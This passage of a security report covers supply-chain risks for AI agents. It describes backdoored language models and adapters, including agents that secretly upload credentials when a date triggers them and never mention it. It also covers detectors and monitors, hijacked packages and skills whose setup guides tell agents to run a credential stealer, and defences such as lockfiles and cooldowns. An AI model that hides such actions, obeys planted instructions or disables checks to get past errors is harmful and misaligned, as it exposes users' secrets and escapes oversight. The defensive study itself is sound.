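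The trigger can be as ordinary as a date. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on two small Qwen models to steal credentials once the date in their instructions reached 2026. On at least 99.6% of requests with a triggering date, the agent made an extra tool call to upload the credentials, usually alongside the call the user wanted. At the models' standard, non-random setting, none of the agents' replies mentioned the upload.

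A file scanner cannot detect the backdoor, which consists only of ordinary numbers in the weights. Standard tests also miss it because they rarely contain the trigger. On 18 benchmarks, the larger poisoned models had almost the same average score as the original model. The smaller ones scored about six points lower, but a user could not have inferred a backdoor from this, since harmless fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) can also lower scores.

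Such an attack needs little data or computing power. Pallakonda and colleagues found that the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and often did with about 1,000, however many clean examples they added. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed about 0.0002% of the weights of Microsoft's Phi-2 model in under six minutes. A trigger then made the model produce a chosen word. The edit did not change the model's most likely next token on any of eight ordinary prompts.

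The harm a backdoor can do depends on what the model controls. If the model runs an agent, it can misuse every tool the agent has. A speech-recognition model can only write a false transcript, although that transcript could contain instructions for the agent that reads it.

### How well researchers can find backdoors

Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. It prompts the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tests which fragments change the model's behaviour in suspicious ways. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate a backdoor.

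Khilar's method examines only model weights. It compares the suspect model with the one it was built from and looks for tokens that the changed weights respond to unusually strongly, using a few harmless fine-tuned models as the baseline.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues instead make the suspect model's output very random, which sometimes makes it perform the hidden action without the trigger.

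| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones |
| Khilar's weight comparison | The original model and about five harmless fine-tuned ones | Named part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' copied model | A clean model and thousands of ordinary prompts | Ranked prompts related to the trigger far above chance for all eight backdoored models |
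| Pallakonda and colleagues' random sampling | The weights and a way to recognise the harmful action | Action appeared on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts at the most random setting, and never in the clean model |
| Tanveer's scanner | The weights | Identified four of five backdoored models, but called the fifth and all 17 clean ones suspicious |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and cover backdoors that always produce the same output. The scanner was less reliable when the trigger made a model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a true rate of 20% could still produce this result.

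The other results also have limits. Khilar's 14 backdoors were in models with under 400 million parameters, and an attacker who trained a model with the detector in mind could hide the trigger without weakening the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues manually added a few groups of trigger-related prompts to their test set, so a defender with a random set might find less. Pallakonda and colleagues already knew which harmful call to look for. Tanveer's scanner flagged every clean model as suspicious, so it may help an investigator find evidence, but it can't be used to approve a model.

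Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. Khilar points out that these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, and cites an argument that backdoors learned from poisoned examples can be recovered. Even so, a scan that finds nothing doesn't guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

A monitor can also watch for the harmful action itself. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor, which checks each tool call before it runs, caught every malicious call in their test and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. It added about half a second per call on average. But every malicious call was the same upload, so the test does not show how well the monitor would catch other kinds.

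### Adapters

An adapter is a small file of changes to a model's weights that specialises the model for a task. Adapters are usually made with a method called LoRA, and Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of them. An agent can download one by name in seconds, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no institution reviews them first.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned an adapter meant to detect prompt injection, which a team might install to protect its agent. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to create a backdoor. The adapter still classified about 95% of ordinary test prompts correctly, but it labeled every attack that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as harmless.

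The backdoor also responded to references to other RFCs (internet standards documents), but much less to similar references to ISO standards. A tester who tried only ISO references would probably have missed it. With a different base model, the adapter responded to the word "per" instead, so test phrases that work for one model may fail for another.

Detectors that examine an adapter's weights can identify poisoned adapters very accurately under favourable conditions. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) correctly classified all 100 test adapters for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they trained the detector on 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters, and the test used the same two kinds of trigger as the training. They also assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade the detector.

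Lelle's results suggest that weight-based detectors don't transfer well between models. One weight measurement separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but did only somewhat better than chance on one with 7 billion. Testing the adapters' behaviour worked on both models without adjustment. According to the fine-tuning survey, an older weight-based detector, PEFTGuard, detected none of the adapters made with a newer attack.

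An adapter's settings name its base model, and some loading functions fetch that model automatically. The adapter and the base model therefore both need a pinned revision, and the team should test them together because the adapter changes how the base model behaves.

### A loading procedure

Each step in this procedure reduces one risk and leaves another:

| Step | What to do | What remains uncertain |
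|---|---|---|
| Format | Accept only safetensors or another data format, and refuse remote code | The loading program may have a bug, and the weights may contain a backdoor |
| Source | Take the full identifier from the publisher's official website | The publisher may be malicious, or an attacker may control its account |
| Pinned revision | Load the reviewed commit by its full hash and keep a copy | The reviewed version may already have been malicious |
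| Isolated loading | Open the model first on a machine without real credentials or internet access | Hidden code may wait until later, and poisoned weights may behave normally |
| Behavioural tests | Run the model on realistic tasks and record every action | The tests may not include the trigger |

The source matters even for a well-known model. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that third parties quickly repackage popular models in smaller versions for personal computers, and can add a backdoor when they do. An agent that searches for the model may find one of these copies first. The team should use the publisher's own smaller version if there is one, or make one itself.

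In Transformers, the loading call should include the commit hash, leave `trust_remote_code` off, and set `use_safetensors=True` so that loading fails instead of falling back to a pickle file. The program around the agent should make this call, so that the agent can't remove a setting to get past an error.

For the behavioural tests, the team can give the model the tools it will have in use, but connect them to a program that records each call without carrying it out. The team should repeat the tasks with different dates, user names and locations, and with more random output. The SilentCall agents would have passed a test that used only a 2025 date. Their replies would also have misled a tester who read nothing else, so the team has to compare the recorded calls with what each task required.

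## Fixing versions and delaying updates

A review covers one version of a component. Whoever controls the component's name can publish a different version the next day, and an installer that takes the newest release will fetch it before anyone has reviewed it. The publisher may have planned the switch from the start, or an attacker may have stolen the publisher's account or upload key.

Agents are most exposed when a command can fetch the latest version of a package every time it runs. Many MCP servers start with an npx command that gives the package name without a version number or with the tag `@latest`. npx sometimes reuses a copy it already has, but otherwise it downloads the newest release. The new code then runs without anyone deciding to update, with access to whatever email, files or databases the server handles.

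Adding a version number to the command, as in `name@1.4.2`, fixes the server's version but not those of its dependencies, which may change the next time npx does a fresh install. It is safer to install the server in a folder with its own lockfile and start it from there.

### An email tool that copied every message

`postmark-mcp` was an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Its publisher had copied the code of Postmark's official MCP server from GitHub. Koi reports that the first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every message to the publisher. The emails still went out normally, so neither the agent nor the user had any reason to notice.

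A reviewer who read any of the first fifteen versions would have found nothing wrong with the code. The publisher also looked respectable, with a real name and a history of legitimate projects. Asking Postmark would have helped, because the company told The Hacker News that it had not developed or authorised the package.

According to The Hacker News, the publisher uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. All fifteen clean versions therefore came out within about two days. Koi presents the case as a trusted tool that became malicious, but users had trusted it only briefly.

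Nobody knows how many people the package affected. The Hacker News reported 1,643 total downloads. Koi estimated about 300 affected organisations by guessing that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and counting each as a separate organisation. It then assumed that 10 to 50 emails a day were stolen from each, or 3,000 to 15,000 a day overall.

These estimates are probably far too high. Eriksen says mirrors and security scanners download each new npm release 60 to 100 times. For 16 releases, that is 960 to 1,600 downloads, which could be nearly all the downloads counted. Some of the remaining downloads were of clean versions, and one organisation may have made several of them.

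The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but Koi points out that copies already installed kept sending the emails.

### Skills that changed after people installed them

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a similar switch on skills.sh, Vercel's skill directory. On 2 July, an attacker copied all the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's genuine skills, which had installs on skills.sh by 5 July.

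On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to the skills. The guide instructed agents to download a program from the attacker's server and run it, and the program stole passwords and access keys. The main skill files still described ordinary tasks, so a reviewer who read only those files would have missed the command. An agent would open the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

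By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. This total doesn't measure the number of victims, because Vercel counts installs rather than users, and Zenity Labs added together the counts for several skills that refer to one another. Some of the installs predate the malicious guide, and many agents may never have opened it.

Researchers spotted one of the same attacker's malicious PyPI packages, `browser-use-headless`, less than two hours after it appeared on 13 July, and another, `paperclip-ai`, within an hour on 20 July. But the skills stayed up for 22 days after they became malicious. Zenity Labs found them by running a large batch of skills in isolation, and Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report.

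An agent that had fixed the skills at their 5 July state would have kept the clean text.

### The hijack of Microsoft's agent-framework

In the `postmark-mcp` and Paperclip skills cases, the attacker owned the component from the beginning. In November 2026, however, an attacker published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, a genuine Microsoft package. The package, a Python toolkit for building agents, has about 41,000 downloads a week, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a report from the security company Wiz.

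| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 18:25 | Microsoft publishes version 1.26.0, which is clean |
| 17 November, 20:35 | The attacker publishes version 1.26.1 |
| Before 21:08 | Somebody restores 1.26.0 as the current version |
| 21:08 | The attacker publishes version 1.26.2 |
| 21:20 to 21:30 | Both malicious versions are gone from PyPI |

Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the end of the window at about 21:20, while Read says only that both versions were gone by 21:30. The account of the first clean-up comes from researchers at OX Security, as relayed by KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*. Removing the first version evidently did not stop the attacker from publishing a second.

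Like the litellm release in March, each malicious version installed a .pth file, so its credential stealer ran every time Python started. It collected passwords and keys from environment variables, credential files and other running programs, with a focus on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The rest of the package worked normally because it still depended on the genuine core library, version 1.26.0.

The second version carried the same stealer under different file names, so anyone who searched only for the first version's files would have missed it. KBY Technologies relays a warning from JFrog that removing the package with `pip uninstall` starts Python, which runs the stealer again. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft recommends rebuilding affected environments and replacing any credentials that may have leaked.

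The damage was probably small for such a well-known package. It normally gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or about 180 in a 45-minute window. The attacker also collected the stolen data through a free web service, which Read confirmed captured at most 50 requests. Several of these may have come from one machine, since the stealer ran every time Python started. Each request could still contain working keys to a company's cloud account.

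As of 22 November, Microsoft had not explained how the attacker got access. According to Read, the project's GitHub repository had no release for version 1.26.1, and the attacker uploaded only a wheel, whereas Microsoft normally also publishes a source distribution. Both facts suggest that the attacker uploaded the file directly to PyPI instead of going through Microsoft's release process.

### How LiteLLM compares

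A similar attack on litellm reached far more machines. The attackers published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026 and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. They had probably stolen an upload key through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its build pipeline. As with `agent-framework`, the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub.

Version 1.82.8 of litellm was more dangerous than 1.82.7. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program imported the affected part of the package, whereas 1.82.8 added a .pth file (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

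The first-hand accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which blocks further downloads. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 that day to check for the malicious versions.

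PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimates that people and automated systems normally install litellm about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times over the period when the malicious versions were available. So about 46% of installs took the newest version, and most of the others presumably had an older version fixed. The official LiteLLM Docker image was safe because it also had an older version fixed.

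In August, Corgea (2026) relayed a larger estimate of about 434,000 exposed build pipelines at more than 2,500 organisations. That is over three times the number of downloads PyPI counted. Cached copies could explain some of the difference, but the estimate may also include pipelines that could have installed a malicious version and didn't.

The first report came from FutureSearch, a company whose agent tools had loaded the package. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) explains that an MCP plugin in the code editor Cursor had installed litellm as a transitive dependency, without anyone at the company choosing to install it that day. The malware started a new Python process, which triggered the malware again, and so on until the machine crashed.

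### How a lockfile keeps out a new version

A lockfile would have protected a project from both hijacks, provided that nobody updated it while the malicious versions were available. It works as follows:

1. The package manager chooses an exact version of every package the project needs, including all transitive dependencies.
2. It writes each version into the lockfile along with a cryptographic hash of the file it would download. The team saves the lockfile with the project's code.
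3. On every later install, the package manager requests those exact versions, even if newer ones exist.
4. It computes the hash of each file it receives and compares it with the recorded one. If they differ, the install stops.
5. The versions change only when somebody updates the lockfile, and a reviewer can then see every package that changed.

Suppose three projects installed `agent-framework` at 20:40 on 17 November. The first had a lockfile from the previous week and got version 1.26.0. The second accepted any version from 1.26 upwards, had no lockfile and got the malicious 1.26.1. The third updated its lockfile then, so it recorded 1.26.1 with a valid hash and would have requested that version on every later install.

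Fixing the version gives most of the protection here. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook points out that checking hashes alone would not have stopped the litellm attack, because the malicious files were real PyPI uploads with valid hashes. Hashes protect against someone tampering with a download or adding a new file to an old release. PyPI now restricts additions to older releases, according to *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026).

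Python users can create lockfiles with `uv lock`, pipenv or `pip-compile --generate-hashes`. PyPI warns that `pip freeze` is not a substitute because it records versions without hashes. pip 26.1 can install from the standard lockfile format, `pylock.toml`, but the *Announcement* from PyPA, the group that maintains pip, describes this feature as experimental.

A lockfile works only if the agent's commands use it. Running `pip install` with a package name bypasses a lockfile made by uv, and running `npm install` with a new package name changes npm's lockfile. The program around the agent should install from the lockfile in a mode that doesn't allow changes to it, such as `pnpm install --frozen-lockfile`. New packages can then go through the separate approval step.

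### Changes that a lockfile does not cover

A lockfile covers only files that the package manager downloads, so it does not cover a tool that runs on somebody else's server. The operator of a remotely hosted MCP server can replace the program at any time, and the agent has no file to compare with a recorded hash. An organisation that uses such a server can run its own copy if the code is available. Otherwise, it has to decide which data it would trust the operator with even if the operator changed the program without disclosing it.

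Lockfiles also do not cover text or programs that a skill fetches later. The malicious Paperclip guide pointed to the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the credential-stealing program without editing the skill. Snyk describes a ClawHub skill that sent Mac and Linux users to a public text page for a setup command. The attackers could change that command without changing the skill or its hash.

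As with `money-radar`, the remedy is to copy the outside text into the approved skill and then record the hash of every file. If a skill must fetch live data, such as exchange rates, the program around the agent should limit it to named addresses, although the data could still contain a prompt injection.

### Approving a changed tool description again

The description of an MCP tool can change without a new installation. The program requests the tool list each time it connects to the server, and the server can also announce a change during a session. After a reviewer approves a harmless description, the server could replace it with one that contains an instruction to the model.

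The program can catch such changes by hashing the descriptions:

1. When a reviewer approves a server, the program collects each tool's name, description and arguments, including the explanation of each argument. It also collects any general instructions the server sends.
2. It puts the fields in a fixed order, so that a harmless reordering does not count as a change. Then it computes a hash for each tool and stores it with the server's identity and the approved text.
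3. At every connection, and after every announced change, it computes the hashes again before the model sees any of the text.
4. If a hash matches, the tool is available as usual. If it differs, or if the tool is new, the program withholds the tool and shows a reviewer the old and new text side by side.
5. If the reviewer accepts the new text, the program stores its hash.

Suppose the currency converter's request for a configuration file first appears in an update. The hash no longer matches, so the request never reaches the model. The reviewer sees one added sentence about an unrelated file, which is much easier to judge than a full description.

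A different hash shows only that something has changed. Most changes will be corrections or new features, and people who are asked to approve many of them will start to do so without reading, as they do with other permission prompts. Fixing the version of a locally installed server prevents most of these approval requests, because its descriptions then change only when the team updates it.

The check also misses changes in what a tool does. Koi says the blind-copy line was the only change in `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16, so the tool's description stayed the same and its hash would still have matched. Fixing the package version would have kept that change out. Neither the hash nor a fixed version would reveal such a change on a remotely hosted server.

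### How cooldowns work

Teams have to update eventually, and a cooldown makes them less likely to install a malicious release when they do. It makes the package manager ignore any version newer than a set age. With a three-day cooldown, an install on 17 November would have skipped `agent-framework` 1.26.1 and chosen 1.26.0, which was five days old.

*Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that many package managers, including Yarn, Deno and Bundler, had added cooldowns by September 2026. The table shows cooldown support in the tools that agents use most for Python and JavaScript.

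| Tool | Setting | Support | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | `min-release-age` | Since version 11.10.0, February 2026 | Off |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge`, in minutes | Since version 10 | One day since version 11, April 2026 |
| uv | `exclude-newer` | Accepts a number of days since version 0.9.17, December 2025 | Off |
| pip | `uploaded-prior-to` | Accepts a number of days since version 26.1, April 2026 | Off |

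Most of these dates come from a list by Willison (2026). In uv and pip, the value `P3D` means three days. A global setting is best for agents because it also applies to quick installs outside any project.

pnpm's default is weaker than it sounds. Robert writes that since version 11 pnpm installs nothing less than 24 hours old. But the release notes in *npm pnpm 11.1.3* describe a "loose" mode, which is on by default. If pnpm selects a version that is too new, this mode adds it to a list of exceptions in the project's settings and continues. A team that wants a firm block should turn on `minimumReleaseAgeStrict`. It should also review any change to the exceptions, since an agent's install can add one.

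Older tools may ignore the setting, as an old version of pnpm did in one attack Nesbitt mentions. He adds that npm 12 rejects settings it does not recognise, but according to npm's changelog, unknown entries in an `.npmrc` file still produce only a warning by default. The simplest way to test the setting is to have the agent's environment request a version published that day and confirm that the install fails.

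An agent can also switch off a local cooldown with one command-line option, so it is safer to enforce the delay on an internal registry. Jurković did this for a company's npm and PyPI packages (*Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, 2026).

A cooldown has to use the publication date from the registry. *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* (Shocm, 2026) explains that Composer, the PHP package manager, added cooldowns later than planned because publishers controlled the dates in its package data, so an attacker could have given a new release an old date. Dates in Git repositories have the same weakness, so a cooldown for skills should start when the organisation first sees a version.

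### How many attacks a delay would have stopped

A cooldown works if the malicious version becomes unavailable before the waiting period ends. The table applies this test to seven attacks. The two-hour figure for `chalk` and `debug`, two JavaScript packages, comes from GitHub, as reported by Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on software. Attackers compromised `telnyx`, a Python library, in the same campaign as `litellm`.

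| Attack | Detected after | Available for | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `agent-framework` | Under 55 minutes | 45 to 55 minutes | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| `chalk` and `debug` | Under about 2 hours | About 2 hours | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| `litellm` | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| `telnyx` | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
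| `paperclip-ai` | Under 1 hour | Up to 6 days | Uncertain | Uncertain | Stopped |
| `browser-use-headless` | Under 2 hours | Up to 13 days | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Paperclip skills | 21 days | 22 days | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

A delay of one or three days would certainly have stopped four of the seven attacks, and a seven-day delay would have stopped five. The table omits `postmark-mcp` because neither Koi nor The Hacker News reports when the publisher deleted it.

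The two uncertain cases are PyPI packages that researchers identified as malware within hours but that may not have been removed as quickly. Zenity Labs found downloads recorded until 26 July. The packages may have stayed available until then, or the later downloads may have come from mirrors. Public malware warnings appeared on the day each package was published, so an installer that waited one day and then checked for warnings would have stopped both, bringing the total to six of seven.

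Other estimates are similar. daily.dev's *Pip 26.1 Ships Dependency Cooldowns and Experimental Lockfile Support* cites research finding that a seven-day delay would have blocked eight of ten attacks. According to pnpm, registries usually remove malicious versions within an hour. That seems optimistic, since only `agent-framework` comes close in the table.

All these figures probably overstate how well cooldowns work. Attacks on popular packages get attention quickly, and the table can't include attacks that nobody has discovered. Attackers can also adapt by programming the malware to stay inactive for two weeks. According to Foma, GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against such attackers.

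A three-day delay is a reasonable starting point for packages because it covers a weekend, when fewer people may be available to investigate a report. For skills, no practical delay is likely to replace a review of the new version, since the Paperclip family survived for 22 days.

### When a security fix has to wait

The main objection to cooldowns is that they also delay security fixes. If maintainers release a fix for a serious vulnerability today, a seven-day cooldown leaves the vulnerable version in place for another week, while attackers can study the fix to learn how the vulnerability works.

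Most tools exempt security updates from the delay. Dependabot, GitHub's service for proposing updates, has waited three days before proposing an ordinary update since July 2026. It still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026), which also describes the wait. Nesbitt reports similar exceptions in the update tool Renovate and in Hex, a package manager for the Elixir language. npm 12 warns the user when its cooldown blocks a security fix.

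An exception to the cooldown for a security fix should require a published vulnerability report that somebody outside the project has checked. An attacker who controls a project's account can call any release an urgent security fix, and an agent that reads the release notes may accept the claim. A person should approve the exception for one exact version, and the cooldown should still apply to that version's dependencies unless the fix also needs new releases of them.

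Cooldowns also block normal releases. Jurković's internal server refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and the ones Jurković looked at were all normal releases. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes an automated build that failed because a transitive dependency, `caniuse-lite`, which has a new version almost every day, was only about four hours old. The error message may also show how to turn the check off, so an agent's instructions should require it to use an older version or ask for help instead.

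### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

A cooldown seems to rely on other people installing new releases first and finding the problems. If everyone waited three days to install a release, an attack might go unnoticed until the fourth day.

The litellm attack gives this objection some support. FutureSearch noticed the malware only because a bug made it crash a machine. Trend Micro's claim that the attackers would still be stealing credentials without the bug goes too far, since PyPI received 13 reports about the package and outside researchers regularly scan new uploads. But the first report came from a victim, and it is unclear how much longer detection would have taken without that report.

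In other cases, detection did not depend on ordinary users. Amazon's security scanner and an independent researcher reported `browser-use-headless`. Reports from PyPI's trusted reporters triggered an automatic quarantine of `telnyx`. These people and programs examine new releases as part of their job, so they would still do so if every company had a cooldown, and the delay gives them time to finish.

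Malware that activates only on a real company's machine is harder to find, and could take longer to detect if everyone delays updates. Large organisations can help by installing new releases immediately on an isolated machine with fake credentials and watching for unexpected connections. Having users wait for different periods would also help, because some would install a new release before others.

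Foma raises a related problem, that people may mistake the waiting period for a check. An update that Dependabot proposes on the fourth day can look as if someone has approved it, when it has only been held for three days. The reviewer still needs to read what changed, and the update request should show whether anyone has examined the new version or it has only passed the waiting period.

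## What registries can prevent, verify and remove

Cooldowns depend on registries removing malicious versions quickly, and full identifiers depend on registries' rules about who may publish under them. An organisation that lets agents load components therefore needs to know what each registry guarantees. None of the five registries below guarantees that a component is safe.

### What five registries check

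All five registries accept uploads from strangers. The official MCP Registry holds descriptions and links for MCP servers, while the programs themselves are hosted on npm, PyPI and similar services.

| Registry | What a publisher must show | Names it blocks | What it scans | How fast malware comes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | An email address that is not disposable, and two-factor login | Near-copies of existing names; it also flags possible typosquats | The format of each archive; outside researchers look for malware | 66% of reports handled within 4 hours, 92% within 24 |
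| npm | An email address | Names that differ from an existing one only in punctuation, and names under other people's prefixes | Every package | About 2 hours for `chalk` and `debug` |
| MCP Registry | A GitHub account or control of a web domain | Any name outside the publisher's own prefix | No code; it leaves this to the package registries | Depends on the registry that holds the code |
| ClawHub | A GitHub account at least a week old | Slugs already in use | Every skill, with VirusTotal and ClawScan | One skill stayed up at least six weeks after a public warning |
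| Hugging Face | An email address | Names under other people's accounts | Every file, whenever a repository changes | Two models within 24 hours of a report |

The table gives the MCP Registry's rules as of its launch in September 2025 and ClawHub's account rule as of February 2026, so either may have changed. The removal times are not comparable because PyPI's percentages cover all the malware reports it processed in 2025, while the other times come from single cases that attracted attention.

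PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing since the start of 2024, which makes it harder to steal a real maintainer's account. It doesn't verify anyone's identity, and an attacker can set it up for a new account in minutes. It also varies in strength, and at the end of 2025 just over half of PyPI's active users had a kind that a fake login page cannot capture.

### Blocked names, placeholders and prefixes

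npm's punctuation rule means that nobody can publish `reactnative` or `react_native`, because `react-native` exists. The rule stops the laziest typosquats. It does nothing about `react-codeshift` and most other invented names, which are too far from any real name.

When npm removes malware, it often publishes an empty package under the same name so that nobody else can take it. An agent that requests the name then installs the harmless package without an error. The task fails later, when the agent's program tries to use the package, and the agent may not work out why. PyPI's administrators can instead prohibit the name, so that pip reports at once that it found nothing. The immediate failure is probably better for an agent.

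A prefix that belongs to one organisation protects every name under it. On npm, only the owner of the scope `@openapitools/` can publish under it, so outsiders cannot register a name that a model invents there. This doesn't help if the model invents the scope as well, because anyone can claim an unused scope. PyPI has no such prefixes. Its organisation accounts, which numbered 7,742 at the end of 2025, let a group manage its projects together but don't stop a stranger from choosing a name in the same style.

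The MCP Registry ties prefixes to identities that users can check. A publisher who signs in through GitHub gets a prefix containing their GitHub account name. To use a prefix based on a web domain, a publisher must prove control of the domain, for example by adding a record to its settings. Under these rules, the person behind `postmark-mcp` could not have listed the server under Postmark's domain.

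That protection disappears if a user copies only the npm package name into an agent's configuration, because npx doesn't check the MCP Registry. An attacker can also buy a maintainer's expired domain and receive the maintainer's password-reset emails, which is why PyPI now checks periodically for expired domains. A registry that grants names based on domains needs a similar check.

### Reserving names that models invent

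A registry could block the names that models tend to invent before attackers register them. Even a short list would help, and it could start with the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, because those come up often. The other 2,178 names average fewer than two mentions each, and the next generation of models will probably invent different ones. Skills would need a longer list, since Yuan and colleagues found more than twice as many invented skill names.

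Blocking all 2,282 package names would affect few honest developers. At the registration rate Churilov found, it would cause at most 25 disputes in six months. PyPI handled more than 500 requests about who owns project names in 2025. Its staff have cleared a nine-month backlog and now look at a new request within a week on average, so a few dozen more should be manageable.

The registry is the safest holder of an invented name, because a blocked name has no owner whose account an attacker could steal. A researcher can also hold names, as Eriksen did with 128 on npm, but each one then depends on the security of that researcher's account, and a placeholder with thousands of downloads would be valuable to a thief. A name could also go to the project whose package name the model probably got wrong, which suits invented names that are one character away from a registered package. The project could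 publish a stub that stops with an error and gives the correct name, although somebody would first have to establish which project that is.

Any such list has to stay private until the blocks are in place. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that after the source code for Anthropic's Claude Code leaked in 2026, an account with a throwaway email address registered two of its internal package names on npm. Both packages were empty at the time. Those names were private rather than invented, but an attacker could register names from a list of invented ones in the same way. The leak probably drew more attention than Churilov's accidental publication, because many developers were trying to build the leaked code.

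Blocking can also reveal the names, because an attacker can try to register thousands of candidates and note which ones the registry refuses. Those names may still be free on another registry, so registries would have to coordinate. They would also need evidence for each name, such as repeated answers from several models, before blocking it. Otherwise someone could nominate the name of a rival's unreleased project to keep the rival from using it.

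### How trusted publishing works

Name rules do not help when an attacker publishes under the real name. The litellm attackers probably did so with a stolen upload token, a password-like key that works until somebody revokes it. Trusted publishing removes the need to store one. Datadog Security Labs describes the maintainer's entry on npm as a policy about who may publish what, and from where. The process has five steps:

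1. A maintainer tells the registry which code repository may publish the package, and which workflow file in it. A workflow file is a script that a build service such as GitHub Actions runs, in this case to build and release the package.
2. When a release starts, the build service gives the workflow a signed identity token. The token names the repository, the workflow file and the branch (the line of development) that the workflow is running from.
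3. The workflow sends this token to the registry, which checks the signature and compares the details with the maintainer's entry.
4. If they match, the registry returns an upload credential that is valid for a short time and only for that package.
5. The workflow uploads the package. It can also attach a provenance attestation, which contains the file's hash and names the repository, commit and workflow that produced it. npm's command-line tool does this by default with trusted publishing, according to Socket.

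Anyone who downloads the package can check the attestation's signature, compute the file's hash and compare the repository with the one they expected.

With trusted publishing, an attacker who steals the upload credential has to use it almost immediately. But a project that adopts this method may still have an old token on some machine, and that token keeps working until a maintainer revokes it or the registry forbids tokens for the package.

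Most uploads still lack this evidence. More than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, but it accounted for only a little over 20% of the files uploaded that year, and 17% of uploads included an attestation. Requiring agents to install only attested packages would therefore exclude most of PyPI. A more practical rule is for the installer to refuse a package's newest release if it lacks an attestation and earlier versions had them, until somebody finds out why. GitHub says the open-source community already investigates packages that suddenly stop using trusted publishing, in case an attacker published them with stolen credentials.

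### What an attestation proves

Suppose version 2.1 of a package has a valid attestation that names the repository `acme/parser`, a commit and the workflow `release.yml`. This proves that the workflow produced exactly this file from that commit. It does not prove that anyone at Acme approved the commit, that the code is harmless, or that the company Acme owns the account `acme`. The attestation's value therefore depends on the attack:

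| Attack | Does trusted publishing stop it? | Can the attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Upload with a stolen token | Yes, once the project has deleted its tokens | Yes, because it is missing |
| Malicious package under a similar name | No | Only if the user knows the real project's repository |
| Takeover of an old repository name | Not on npm before October 2026 | Not if the user checks only the repository's name |
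| Release from an unapproved branch | Only if the maintainer has restricted releases | Yes, if somebody checks the branch |
| Malicious code in an approved release | No | No |

An attacker can also compromise a build without changing the project's code. Build services cache files between runs to save time, and altered cache files can put malicious code into a release that has a genuine attestation. GitHub describes a 2026 change that limits less trusted workflows' ability to alter a cache that release workflows use.

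### A repository name that changes hands

The security company Bloom found that npm's Trusted Publishing identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID number (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). Bloom found more than 1,500 packages that an attacker could have published to without stealing any credentials. GitHub, which runs npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

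GitHub, like Hugging Face, redirects requests when a publisher changes its name. GitHub's *Repo-jacking explained* (2024) notes that the redirect ends if someone else creates a repository at the old address.

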